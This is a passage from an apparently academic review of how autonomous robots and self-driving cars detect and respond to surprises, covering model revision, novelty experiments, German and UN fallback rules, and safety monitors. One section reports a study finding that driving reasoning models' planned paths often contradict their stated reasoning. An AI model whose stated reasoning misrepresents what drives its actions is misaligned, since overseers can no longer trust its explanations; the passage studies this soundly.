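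*Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) points out that a robot in a complex setting can't explain every new observation, and that few of them matter to its task. The robot therefore has to choose which ones to explain. An observation that matters can also be good news. For example, if a robot is moving two books to a library and finds the second already there when it puts down the first, it should notice that the rest of its plan is unnecessary.

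Suppose the underwater vehicle veers to the right. Langley suggests two possible causes, a cross current and a misaligned propeller. The vehicle could tell them apart by turning around. A current would then push it to its left, while a misaligned propeller would still pull it to the right.

Next, the vehicle repairs only the part of its model that was wrong, by adding the current to its steering program or correcting its model of the propeller. Relearning everything would take too long, and most of its knowledge is still good. Then it makes a new plan, perhaps with a new goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a program called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which responds to a surprise by reasoning about which goals to pursue. Such a program might have the vehicle leave its survey and head for calmer water.

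In *R-HTN* (2026), an agent projects its plan several actions ahead before acting and checks whether it will break a standing rule, such as one against entering a "red zone". If so, the agent looks for a repaired plan that still reaches the user's goal but stays out of the zone for those next few actions.

Sometimes the system needs a skill it doesn't have. The robot in *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) learns to recover by combining skills it already has with low-level movements, and its learning program can call the planner as it learns. The designers chose this over preset recovery rules or asking a human.

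### Revising after one observation

Goal-driven systems traditionally use rules that people wrote. A more recent program, WorldCloner, learns its rules and can revise them after a single contradictory event. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested it in small grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal. In one, a yellow key opens a door until the experimenters change the lock so only a blue key works. In another, lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on.

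A neural network chooses the agent's actions, and a separate set of rules predicts their effects. Each rule consists of a range of situations, an action and the resulting change. After every action, the program compares what happened with what the rules predicted.

| What the program finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A rule covers the situation and predicted the effect | Nothing |
| A rule predicted the effect but did not cover the situation | Widens the rule's range |
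| A rule covers the situation but predicted a different effect | Splits the range and records the exception |
| No rule fits | Creates a rule for exactly this situation |

When the yellow key fails, the third row applies, and the program narrows the old rule. The agent then practises in a simulation that runs on the revised rules, so it needs fewer attempts in the real grid. Balloch and colleagues report that it needed fewer real interactions than learning programs that had no world model or used a neural network as one. Ordinary learning agents usually need many interactions to adapt. In *NovGrid* (2022), which introduced these grid worlds, one such agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 games, before the experimenters changed the world. It took about 300,000 more steps to recover, or roughly 1,200 games at the same average length.

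WorldCloner's speed comes from bold generalisation. If a range runs from $I_{\min}$ to $I_{\max}$ and the program sees the same effect at a new point $s$, the widened range is

$$I^*_{\min} = \min(s, I_{\min}), \qquad I^*_{\max} = \max(s, I_{\max})$$

Suppose the agent has moved forward successfully at positions 2 to 5 and then at position 8. The rule now also covers positions 6 and 7, where the agent has never tried moving forward. The program checks the wider range against its other rules, but those won't include a wall the agent hasn't met. In a grid world, the agent finds the wall by walking into it and then splits the rule.

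The design also assumes that the agent's sensors, possible actions and mission stay the same. That assumption holds when a lock has changed, but not when a dirty camera lens changes what the sensors report. A program that relies on a single observation could then rewrite a correct rule.

### Mutual Information Surprise

In their work on Mutual Information Surprise (journal version 2026), Wang and colleagues require more evidence before a system reacts. Shannon and Bayesian surprise each score one observation, whereas Mutual Information Surprise scores a batch and checks whether the new data have changed how well the system can predict outputs from inputs. For a robot that maps pollution, the input is a location and the output is the pollution level there.

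Mutual information, $I(x;y)$, is the amount by which knowing the input $x$ reduces uncertainty about the output $y$. The system estimates it from its first $n$ observations, then again after $m$ more:

$$\text{MIS} = \hat{I}_{n+m} - \hat{I}_n$$

The estimate drifts even when nothing is wrong, so Wang and colleagues calculated how far it should move. If the true mutual information has not changed, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ the result lies in the range

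$$\log\frac{m+n}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{\sqrt{2m\log(2/\rho)}\,\log(m+n)}{m+n}$$

With 100 old observations, 10 new ones and $\rho = 0.1$, the normal range is about −0.24 to +0.43. A result below this range means the system has stopped learning, perhaps because it keeps sampling the same place, or because the world has become noisier or changed. A result above it can mean a real discovery, but it also occurs when a system moves quickly into new areas without checking what it finds.

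The system's response depends on the cause. If it has been sampling too narrowly, it explores more, and if it has been exploring too fast, it goes back to verify. If the relationship between inputs and outputs seems to have changed, the system splits into two copies. One keeps the old data, the other keeps only the new data, and both continue to collect observations. The first copy to detect another such change is deleted, and the other becomes the main model. Wang and colleagues never let the system react to a single observation, because it needs more evidence to tell whether an odd reading is informative or a mistake.

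They first tried the measure on an artificial rule in which the output is the last digit of the input. The system began with 100 examples between 0 and 30.

| New data | Mutual Information Surprise |
|---|---|
| The same rule, with inputs from 30 to 100 | Stayed in the normal range |
| One familiar example, repeated 100 times | Fell below the range |
| New inputs with random digits as outputs | Fell below the range |
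| Inputs always far from any earlier one | Rose above the range |
| Random outputs at first, then correct ones | Rose above the range |
| New inputs that follow a different rule | Rose above the range |

The one-observation measures fluctuated erratically, even in the first case, where nothing about the rule had changed.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues simulated ten mobile sensors mapping pollution on a 50-by-50 grid. Wind and decay changed the pollution levels, and a new source appeared every 50 time steps. They tested four standard strategies for choosing where to sample, running each one alone, with their own reaction policy, and with a common alternative that discards all old data when accumulated Shannon surprise passes a threshold.

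| How the sensors choose where to sample | Error, strategy alone | Error, discarding old data | Error, with the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, then resample near a Shannon surprise | 6.64 | 19.98 | 1.60 |
| Spread out, then resample near a Bayesian surprise | 2.79 | 14.78 | 0.87 |
| Balance representative and uncertain places | 2.02 | 75.63 | 1.53 |
| Balance distant places and places where models disagree | 2.07 | 35.67 | 1.49 |

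Without the new policy, the strategies still did worse, even when they could take 25 samples at each step and the versions with the policy took only 10. In a separate run, the experimenters turned off the pollution sources, and the policy stopped intervening once the map settled.

The most important result for the argument about revision is that a system that discarded its old data whenever surprise accumulated did three to 37 times worse than one that didn't react at all. Careless revision can therefore do more harm than none. The experiment was also more forgiving than driving, since the sensors could take more readings when the data were uncertain, and a bad map hurt nobody. A car that meets a dark traffic light has only one observation and may have to act before it gets another.

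### Software that relearns what its actions do

Some software already adjusts itself while it runs, using a model of what each adjustment will achieve. Samin, Walton and Bencomo (2025), in *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt*, used surprise to correct such a model in a simulated network that keeps copies of data on several servers. The software can choose a sparse layout, which uses less bandwidth and writes data faster, or one with spare links, which is more reliable. It must keep bandwidth and writing time below set limits and the number of active links above a set minimum.

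The software starts with no opinion about what each layout does. After each choice, it calculates how far the result differed from its belief and uses that surprise, $S$, to set an adaptation rate:

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

The rate is the weight that the software shifts from its current belief back to its initial state of ignorance. It depends on the size of the surprise and on $P_c$, a human's estimate of how changeable the environment is. With $P_c = 0.6$, a surprise of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.13 and a surprise of 2 gives a rate of 0.75, so a large surprise makes the software forget most of what it had learned.

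Samin and colleagues compared the result with a fixed model that experts had written. In the first four of seven scenarios, the software chose layouts much as the expert model did, without needing the experts' time. In the last three, which had frequent equipment failures, its behaviour became erratic. It did worst in the scenario where a whole site failed, which is when relearning would have been most valuable. It also sometimes sacrificed reliability for targets that were already safe, and its average score did not show this.

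The method also had trouble with $P_c$, which a human sets. When $P_c$ was 0.333, the software used only the sparse layout after the first 100 steps, and values above 0.667 made its choices inconsistent. Making the first 50 choices at random improved results in the difficult scenarios, probably because it gave the software experience of a disorderly environment. Engineers can let software choose at random in a simulator, but not in a car on a public road.

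### Experiments with deliberate novelty

The largest organised test of model revision was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), run by the US military research agency DARPA. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes its aim as building systems that act appropriately when events violate the assumptions in their model of the world. The programme sorted novelties into types, such as new objects, rules or goals, and into easy, medium and hard versions. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), Chadwick, Chao and colleagues began to map these types to situations the US Navy might face.

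Langley proposed that experimenters plot a system's performance over time and mark each change they make to the world. The line should drop after each change and climb again as the system adapts. He also recommended measuring detection and recovery separately, since a system may be slow at one and quick at the other. He expected systems to recover more easily from new kinds of objects than from changes in how things interact. He predicted that a change to the whole environment would hurt performance more than a local one, but that systems would recover from it faster because they would see more examples.

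One SAIL-ON contest used the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator had each agent play 100 games against three standard opponents, introduced a novelty in one of the games and kept it for the rest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) compares one agent with its best competitor.

| Novelty | Detection score, agent / best competitor | Games won, agent / best competitor |
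|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% / 64% |
| New class, easy | 40% / 20% | 71% / 58% |
| New class, medium | 47% / 20% | 65% / 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% / 24% | 29% / 43% |
| Changed attribute, easy | 90% / 80% | 70% / 62% |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90% / 90% | 94% / 69% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75% / 20% | 62% / 46% |
| Changed representation, easy | 52% / 3% | 75% / 58% |
| Changed representation, medium | 32% / 13% | 78% / 51% |
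| Changed representation, hard | 32% / 20% | 82% / 68% |

The agent beat the best competitor on eight of the nine novelties. On the hard new class, though, its win rate fell to 29%, barely above the 25% an average player would achieve in a four-player game. Its detection score there was still twice the competitor's, so detecting a change did not ensure a good response.

Win rates are an imperfect measure of adaptation. The agent won more games with the medium attribute change than with no novelty at all, so that change evidently helped it. It also won 82% of games with a change that it seldom detected, perhaps because its old strategy still worked. An experiment can show that revision caused a result only if it also tests the same agent with revision switched off. *NovGrid* includes a measure for this, called resilience, which compares an agent that has not adapted with one that acts at random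 in the changed world.

In *NovPhy* (2023), which tests physical reasoning in a game with altered physics, human players detected the novelty in almost every trial, usually in the first level where it appeared. In several scenarios, players who took longer to notice it also adapted less well. Software agents had 40 trials for each combination of novelty and scenario, while a driver normally gets one.

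### Driving systems that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Since 2025, several developers have built driving systems from neural networks that had already learned about the world from large amounts of text and images. They train the network to describe a scene in words and reason about it before it plans a path. Its earlier training may have covered power cuts, for example, even if no engineer thought to include them. This gives it far more possible explanations, so it can handle more surprises by ordinary belief update. It doesn't revise its model on the road, because its training is over by then.

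NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving system that reasons about the causes of what it sees. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only predicted a path, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often. It responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. These are NVIDIA's own results. ByteDance's *UniUGP* (2025) describes a system that also generates video of what may happen next, so it can combine verbal reasoning with a prediction of how the scene will move.

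Independent scenes are still hard for such systems. *BLUE* (2026) gives results from a simulated test with rare events such as animals on the road and complete blockages. Using language better raised the success rate from 55% to 59%, so the improved system still failed in about two of every five attempts.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning controls the driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand recorded scenarios with road closures, accidents, bad weather and other unusual conditions. Reasoning models did better in these scenarios than models that don't reason, but the reasoning models' planned paths often contradicted their stated reasoning. When the experimenters removed or corrupted the reasoning, the path changed only slightly. Engineers therefore can't assume that a car will act on a sensible explanation.

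Better training data may help. For *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled about 416,000 video frames from rare driving situations, linking each important object to what the car should infer from it and do about it. Training on these labels improved the reasoning and the predicted paths of the eight models they tested. It also saved an average of 0.32 seconds a frame, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than four metres.

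### Objections to revising on the road

Most of the successes come from games or simulations, where failure does little harm. The agent in the grid world has to experience a novelty to learn of it, for example by stepping on lava to find out that it has become safe. If the lava isn't safe, the game ends and another begins. Langley himself rejects standard trial-and-error learning for physical systems when no simulation is available, because it can need millions of attempts. He also assumes that the changed conditions last long enough to be worth learning, so his approach is better suited to a power cut that lasts all evening than to a lorry that sheds its load in front of the car.

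*Narrative based Postdictive Reasoning for Cognitive Robotics* (2013) warns that when several events could explain an unexpected reading, choosing the wrong one can create further false beliefs. A robot that finds a door open and concludes that someone used a key will also believe that a person with a key is nearby.

More data help the system choose between two explanations only if the explanations predict different things. A power cut and a dirty camera lens both make traffic lights look dark. If the car's model rates them equally likely after one dark light, it should still do so after ten, because both explanations predict all ten. The brake lights of the car in front can help distinguish them. Suppose they would be clearly visible 99% of the time in a power cut but only 10% of the time with a dirty lens. Seeing them clearly then raises the odds of a power cut from even to about ten to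 one. Checking the brake lights serves the same purpose as turning the underwater vehicle round, but a car may not have time to check.

The most serious difficulty for road vehicles is validation, the work of showing that a system is safe enough before the public depends on it. If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10 million kilometres. If a car then revises its model and drives another 5 kilometres safely, that new driving alone gives the same confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 5 kilometres. The earlier evidence still counts for the parts that didn't change, but nobody may know how the revision affects them. Thousands of cars that learned from different streets would also become different systems, and testing one would be little evidence that another is safe. Marron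 and colleagues suggest that vehicles share what they learn, which would reduce those differences but could spread one car's mistake to the whole fleet.

Supporters of revision can answer that nobody has validated the original model for the surprising situation either. The tests can't have covered every combination of events, and a large mismatch between prediction and observation is evidence that they missed this one. The choice is then between an untested correction and a model that has just made a bad prediction. This reply is good when the vehicle must keep moving, but weaker when the vehicle can wait safely.

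### Limited, temporary and checked revisions

Designers can restrict what a system may revise. It might be allowed to change its estimate of tyre grip or mark a lane as closed, but not to alter its rules about red lights or pedestrians. Similarly, the agent in *R-HTN* changes its plan to satisfy its standing rules. Such limits make validation easier because engineers can test the permitted range of changes in advance. However, the system can't make a revision that nobody thought to permit, and handling such cases was the reason for allowing revision. Even a permitted change that sounds cautious, such as treating dark signals as four-way stops, is dangerous if the signals only look dark because the camera lens is dirty.

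A revision can also be temporary. The car could use it for one street or one hour, then return to its original model and send a record to the engineers, who would decide whether to make the change permanent. The split in Wang and colleagues' policy goes further by keeping the old model in use beside the new one until further evidence counts against one of them. Making a revision temporary protects later journeys better than the present one, because a temporary error can still cause a crash.

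The third safeguard is to check each plan before acting on it. But the check in *R-HTN* depends on predictions, and if these come from a mistaken revision, an unsafe plan can pass. For example, a car that wrongly infers a power cut will predict that cross traffic will stop.

A stricter check would test the plan against every explanation that is still plausible. At the dark junction, stopping and then crossing is acceptable if the power is out, but not if the lens is dirty and the light is red. Waiting at the line while the car looks for brake lights or lit shop windows is acceptable in both cases. A car that followed this rule would revise its model freely, but would act on the revision only if the action was also acceptable under the other explanations. In the first seconds after a surprise, it would usually slow down or stop.

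## The case for reaching a safe state first and consulting humans afterwards

A car that slows or stops after an unexpected event gains time, and the view behind most road law is that it should use that time to involve people. The car handles the first seconds alone, using manoeuvres that humans chose and tested beforehand. Once it is stable, a human helps decide whether it may move again. Engineers correct the world model later and review the correction before any vehicle uses it.

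Reaching a safe state first and consulting humans afterwards avoids the main weakness of each of the other two positions. The off-switch calculation favours asking a human only if waiting does little harm, which is usually true once a car has parked. Revising a model on the road is dangerous mainly because nobody has tested the result, and under this approach no vehicle acts on an untested revision. However, some vehicles will stop when they could have carried on safely. The approach also assumes that a machine can reach a safe state just after its model has failed.

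People judge better when they aren't in a hurry. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel observes that humans are best at reacting to the unexpected but likely to err in emergencies. Under stress, they act as they were trained to in normal operation. He would let automation override a human only when someone must act immediately to prevent an accident.

### Three rules from a German commission

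In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars, including a former constitutional judge, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty rules, the best known of which concern whom a car may harm when it can't avoid a collision. Rules 17 to 19 cover who should act after something unexpected happens.

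Rule 17 requires manufacturers to design highly automated vehicles that almost never need to hand control to the driver abruptly. The Commission argued, partly on practical grounds, that a driver who might have to take over at any second would gain nothing from the automation. It wanted drivers to have an appropriate transition period. If an emergency leaves no time for one, the vehicle should keep control and bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

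British law includes this delay in its definition of a takeover request. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act headed *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024) defines a "transition demand" as a demand that the person in charge assume control by the end of a set period, which begins when the vehicle issues the demand.

Rule 19 requires the vehicle to enter a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. The Commission did not define that condition but called for a common definition.

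In Rule 18, the Commission distinguished systems that learn during development from "self-learning" systems, which keep improving themselves while in use. It would permit self-learning that makes driving safer, provided the system meets the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle. In 2017 it did not think the technology was ready, and it wanted the law to bar self-learning systems from safety-critical functions until developers could be sure enough that the systems judge situations correctly. For example, a car could learn its owner's driving style but could not learn a new way to read traffic lights.

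The Commission proposed that manufacturers learn collectively, though more slowly, by reporting situations that their vehicles had misread to a central catalogue run by a neutral body. The catalogue would help to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Vehicles would also check themselves and disable an automated function if a critical update had not been installed. Waymo followed a version of this process on its own when it changed its software after the San Francisco power cut.

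### What German law requires of the vehicle and its supervisor

Germany turned these principles into detailed duties in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles with no driver. Such a vehicle may drive itself only in an approved area and must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off automated driving and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole journey, so the vehicle must be able to detect when it should stop.

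| Event | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| It could continue only by breaking a traffic rule | Enter a minimal risk condition and propose a way to continue |
| It reaches a limit of its system or its approved area, or develops a fault that impairs automated driving | Enter a minimal risk condition |
| The supervisor switches off automated driving | Enter a minimal risk condition |
| The radio link to the supervisor fails, or an intruder gains access to it | Enter a minimal risk condition |
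| The supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people | Refuse, and enter a minimal risk condition |

A surprise counts as a trigger only if the system detects that it has reached one of its limits. A car whose world model doesn't include power cuts might pass a dark traffic light without meeting any condition in the table, because it would detect no fault in itself and might not detect that it was about to break a rule.

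Human instructions can also take a vehicle beyond its limits. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of police diverting a driverless lorry from a motorway. The detour may be outside the lorry's operational design domain, and the lorry may then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

The German Act defines a minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle has stopped in the safest place possible and switched on its hazard lights. The aim is to keep its occupants, other road users and third parties as safe as possible, with due regard to the traffic. The Act leaves the vehicle to choose the manoeuvre that brings it to this condition.

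Suppose a removal van is parked across a driverless shuttle's lane, and the only way past is over a solid white line. The shuttle stops behind the van and switches on its hazard lights. It proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor the data she needs to assess the proposal. She must contact any passengers without delay. If the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic, she must authorise it. The shuttle then drives round the van by itself.

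The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre of her own, but the shuttle must check it and refuse if it would put anyone in danger. Milli and colleagues asked when a robot should disobey a fallible human, and in Germany it may do so in order to stop. The shuttle stays where it is unless both it and the supervisor accept the manoeuvre across the line. However, the two checks are not independent, because the supervisor relies on data from the shuttle.

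European Union law also bars remote operators from driving fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of these vehicles. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the regulation's definition of a "remote intervention operator", who may carry out tasks from outside the vehicle but "shall not drive" it.

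### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. They are set out in two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

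A global technical regulation has no direct legal force. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country in the underlying treaty should begin to bring all or part of the regulation into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

The other, UN Regulation No. 185, sets the conditions for approving vehicles. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object to the regulation, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a shorter estimate, of about a month, for the new rules to take effect.

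Both texts depend heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A co-chair of the drafting group said the regulations rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), from a database of vehicle rules. Humans therefore still set the machine's limits beforehand, but the manufacturer proposes many of them and the authorities examine its reasoning.

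According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, fallback duties depend on whether the design relies on a person in the vehicle. If the design includes a "fallback user", the system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. A vehicle designed without a fallback user must always be able to reach a safe state by itself.

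In SAE International's interpretation, the stop should meet the same standard in both cases. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance that will accompany the rules, holds that any vehicle leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place that traffic rules allow. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a recommendation to omit one explanation from the guidance because the drafting group had not fully explored how fallback differs between the two designs.

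The UN texts call the safe state a "mitigated risk condition". The term has the same initials as "minimal risk condition" and means much the same thing, but it implies less, since a stop can reduce risk without reducing it to the minimum.

The UN rules only partly meet the Commission's call for a common definition. They set out when a vehicle must enter a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or exactly what state it should end in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises wording that would fill some of this gap. Under that wording, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights too. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, according to SAE's *ADS* (2026), and manufacturers don't have to report a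 stop in one if the vehicle reached the required condition.

The later steps of the sequence are even less complete. The first version of the rules does not address remote assistance, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* does require the system to be able to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety agents at the scene, such as an order to move out of the way. The manufacturer may also arrange for remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle. The forum may adopt the draft guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

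### Precedents from fighter aircraft and nuclear power

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Its designers gave priority to doing no harm, then to not hindering the pilot, and only then to avoiding the ground. The system therefore waits until about a second and a half before recovery would become impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

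The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at over 8 g, and his F-16 dived from about 5,200 metres. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. The system began to pull the aircraft up at about 2,700 metres, at a speed of about 1,200 kilometres an hour.

The system only had to detect that a crash was coming and carry out a manoeuvre that is nearly always right. It could do both without determining why the aircraft was diving. Cars have no equivalent manoeuvre, because braking can cause one collision while preventing another. They also have to avoid moving road users, whereas the aircraft system had to avoid ground whose position was already mapped.

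Nuclear engineers plan for a much longer period without human action. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the time a plant can maintain a safety function without its staff the grace period, which typically lasts 20 minutes to 12 hours. In Germany and several other countries, designers automate whatever the plant needs in the first 30 minutes of any accident it is designed to withstand. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or mains power, using gravity, natural circulation and stored water.

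The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows why engineers want operators to have time. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Misled by an instrument, the operators then believed the reactor's cooling system held too much water, and they cut the flow within minutes. About half the core melted. Giving operators time reduces the pressure to act quickly, but it doesn't stop them from making a hasty change.

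A safe state also may not last. An hour after shutdown, a reactor still produces more than 1% of its full-power heat, so somebody must eventually act to keep it cool. Engineers can calculate how long the staff have to do this. It is harder to calculate how long a stopped car will stay safe, because that depends on where the car is and what is coming up behind it.

### Relying on a model that has just failed

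The main objection to this view is that a car must use its world model to reach a safe state. If the surprise showed that the model was wrong, the fallback manoeuvre may be wrong too.

A fallback manoeuvre can rely on a much simpler model of the world than a normal journey does. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Its model must include what is close in front and behind, but not why a traffic light is dark. Driving to another place to stop requires a more detailed model.

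| Where the car stops | What its world model must get right | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | The next 24 metres, and the traffic behind | 3.5 seconds |
| At the roadside | The above, plus the space beside the car and any cyclists or parked vehicles | About 10 seconds |
| In the nearest parking spot | The above, plus junctions, signals, pedestrians and the route | Several minutes |

Doubt about a car's model of the world is a reason to stop at once, but the danger from other traffic is often a reason to drive on to a safer place. The car can't act on both reasons if the error in its model concerns its immediate surroundings. Suppose its software can't detect red cars. If it pulls over, it may hit a parked red car that it would have avoided by stopping in its lane. It may also fail to brake for a red car just ahead.

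Engineers can test a few fallback manoeuvres more thoroughly than every journey a car might make. Under European Commission proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would be asked to justify their choice of test scenarios for the fallback response. Assessors could also test a vehicle outside its operational design domain, where its model of the world is more likely to be wrong, but they could test only for the errors they think of.

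Another answer is to add a monitor, a second program that overrides the first when it sees danger. Suppose that the main system produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 surprises and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in 100 (these numbers are invented). If their failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 surprises. Now suppose that one dangerous plan in ten has a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a fault in a shared camera. The probability becomes

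$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00011$$

or about one in 9,200. Making the monitor perfect at everything else would improve this only to one in 10,000, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

Asking a human for help may not correct an error if the human relies on the same faulty data, as happened in a 1996 air crash that Harel recounts. Maintenance workers had left adhesive tape over the ports that measure air pressure on a Boeing 757, so the pilots of Aeroperú Flight 603 got false readings of their speed and height. They asked air traffic control for help, but the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's transponder and was wrong too. The aircraft hit the sea 29 minutes after take-off, killing all 70 people on board.

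### Independent and integrated monitors

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) examines how far monitors can solve the problem. It divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the world, and action, which uses that model to plan. Perception usually needs machine learning, whose behaviour engineers can't fully predict. A monitor built from conventional software, which engineers know how to verify, can check whether a plan is safe given the model. But the monitor also needs a model, and the monitor's value depends on where that model comes from.

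An independent monitor has its own sensors and makes little use of the main system's plans. Jha and colleagues recommend such monitors for two jobs. One is last-second protection, such as braking when the monitor's radar detects an obstacle. The other is checking that the car is still within its operational design domain, for example on a motorway in daylight. Both jobs are simple enough for conventional software.

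A monitor with so little information can also do harm. For example, the main system may move a car to one side of its lane to give a cyclist more room. A lane-keeping monitor that does not account for cyclists could steer the car back towards the cyclist.

An integrated monitor checks the main system's plan several steps ahead, so it needs a much fuller model. If conventional software builds that model, it will probably be less accurate than the main one and cause false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the main system could use it too. A model built with machine learning would be as hard to verify as the main one, and engineers will probably have spent less time and money developing it. Jha and colleagues therefore think an integrated monitor should use the main system's model, or build one from much the same sensors and software.

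An independent monitor leaves most of the objection unanswered. It can catch an imminent collision, but a longer manoeuvre, such as driving to a parking spot, still depends on the model that was wrong.

### Assuring the model itself

Jha and colleagues conclude that engineers should concentrate on making the model trustworthy. It doesn't have to be exact, only "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world. If $M$ is the model and $W$ is the world, then

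$$\text{Safe}(M) \subseteq \text{Safe}(W)$$

where $\text{Safe}$ stands for the set of safe actions in each. The model may therefore rule out harmless actions, but it must never approve a harmful one.

Under one proposal, the model should predict each sensor's next reading, and the sensor should return only the difference. The system makes a small correction when the difference is small and treats a large difference as a surprise. It therefore keeps its existing information about a scene when a single sensor reading conflicts with it.

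In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, and it never established where she was going.

In Jha and colleagues' proposed design, a second, slower program looks for the cause of a surprise. If only one sensor's readings differ from the prediction, the program can ignore that sensor for a while. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, it can move the car into the shade of a lorry. When many sensors' readings differ at once, the world has probably changed in a way the model didn't predict, so the program corrects the model or, in extreme cases, rebuilds it from new sensor data. Most of this is belief update, since the model gains no new kinds of object.

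The slower program also tries to prevent surprises. If a lorry blocks the view, the program adds a "ghost" vehicle to the model, and the car plans as if a real one could be behind the lorry. If many brake lights come on ahead, the program increases the model's uncertainty about the road beyond them.

Jha and colleagues argue that additions like these only make the model more cautious, so mistakes in them can't make it less safe. This is true as long as the car still has a safe action to choose. If so many possible obstacles are added that every action looks unsafe, the model no longer helps the car decide.

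The argument is weaker for another example, in which a camera reports a bicycle on a motorway because a van ahead has a picture of one on its rear. Bicycles aren't allowed on the motorway, so the slower program infers that the object must be the van. This is sensible, but it removes a possibility from the model instead of adding one, and similar reasoning could remove a real cyclist who had strayed onto the motorway.

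The design also can't respond to an error that causes no surprise. The car that can't detect red cars will neither predict nor observe any, so its predictions will match its observations until it hits one. Jha and colleagues call this a systemic fault and want developers to eliminate such faults before release. They suggest running the software in a simulator and comparing its model of the world with the simulated world.

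They think a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance that no systemic faults remain. According to studies they cite, proving overall safety by test driving would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in. It would include red cars, but if the builders had forgotten power cuts, the test would not reveal that the model lacked them.

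Jha and colleagues present a concept without a case study. They say a critical next step is to find out whether surprises always occur when they should, perhaps by deliberately corrupting sensor readings in a simulator.

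## Whether a system can tell that its model is wrong

If a car doesn't detect that a closed lane contradicts its model, it drives in at full speed, whether its designers wanted it to stop, ask a human or revise the model. Too many false alarms also do harm, because the car stops for shadows or its engineers make it slower to react.

The car has to find the error in its world model using much the same sensors and software that produced it. Engineers have four main methods for this, and each misses a different kind of mistake.

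### Four ways to detect a wrong model

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the data on which engineers trained the system. The simplest version uses the network's own confidence, so that an object counts as unfamiliar if no label for it scores above, say, 60%. But neural networks can give a confident label to a kind of object that was never in their training data, so many tests look inside the network instead. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$, that summarises the scene. The test measures how far this list lies from the average for the training images:

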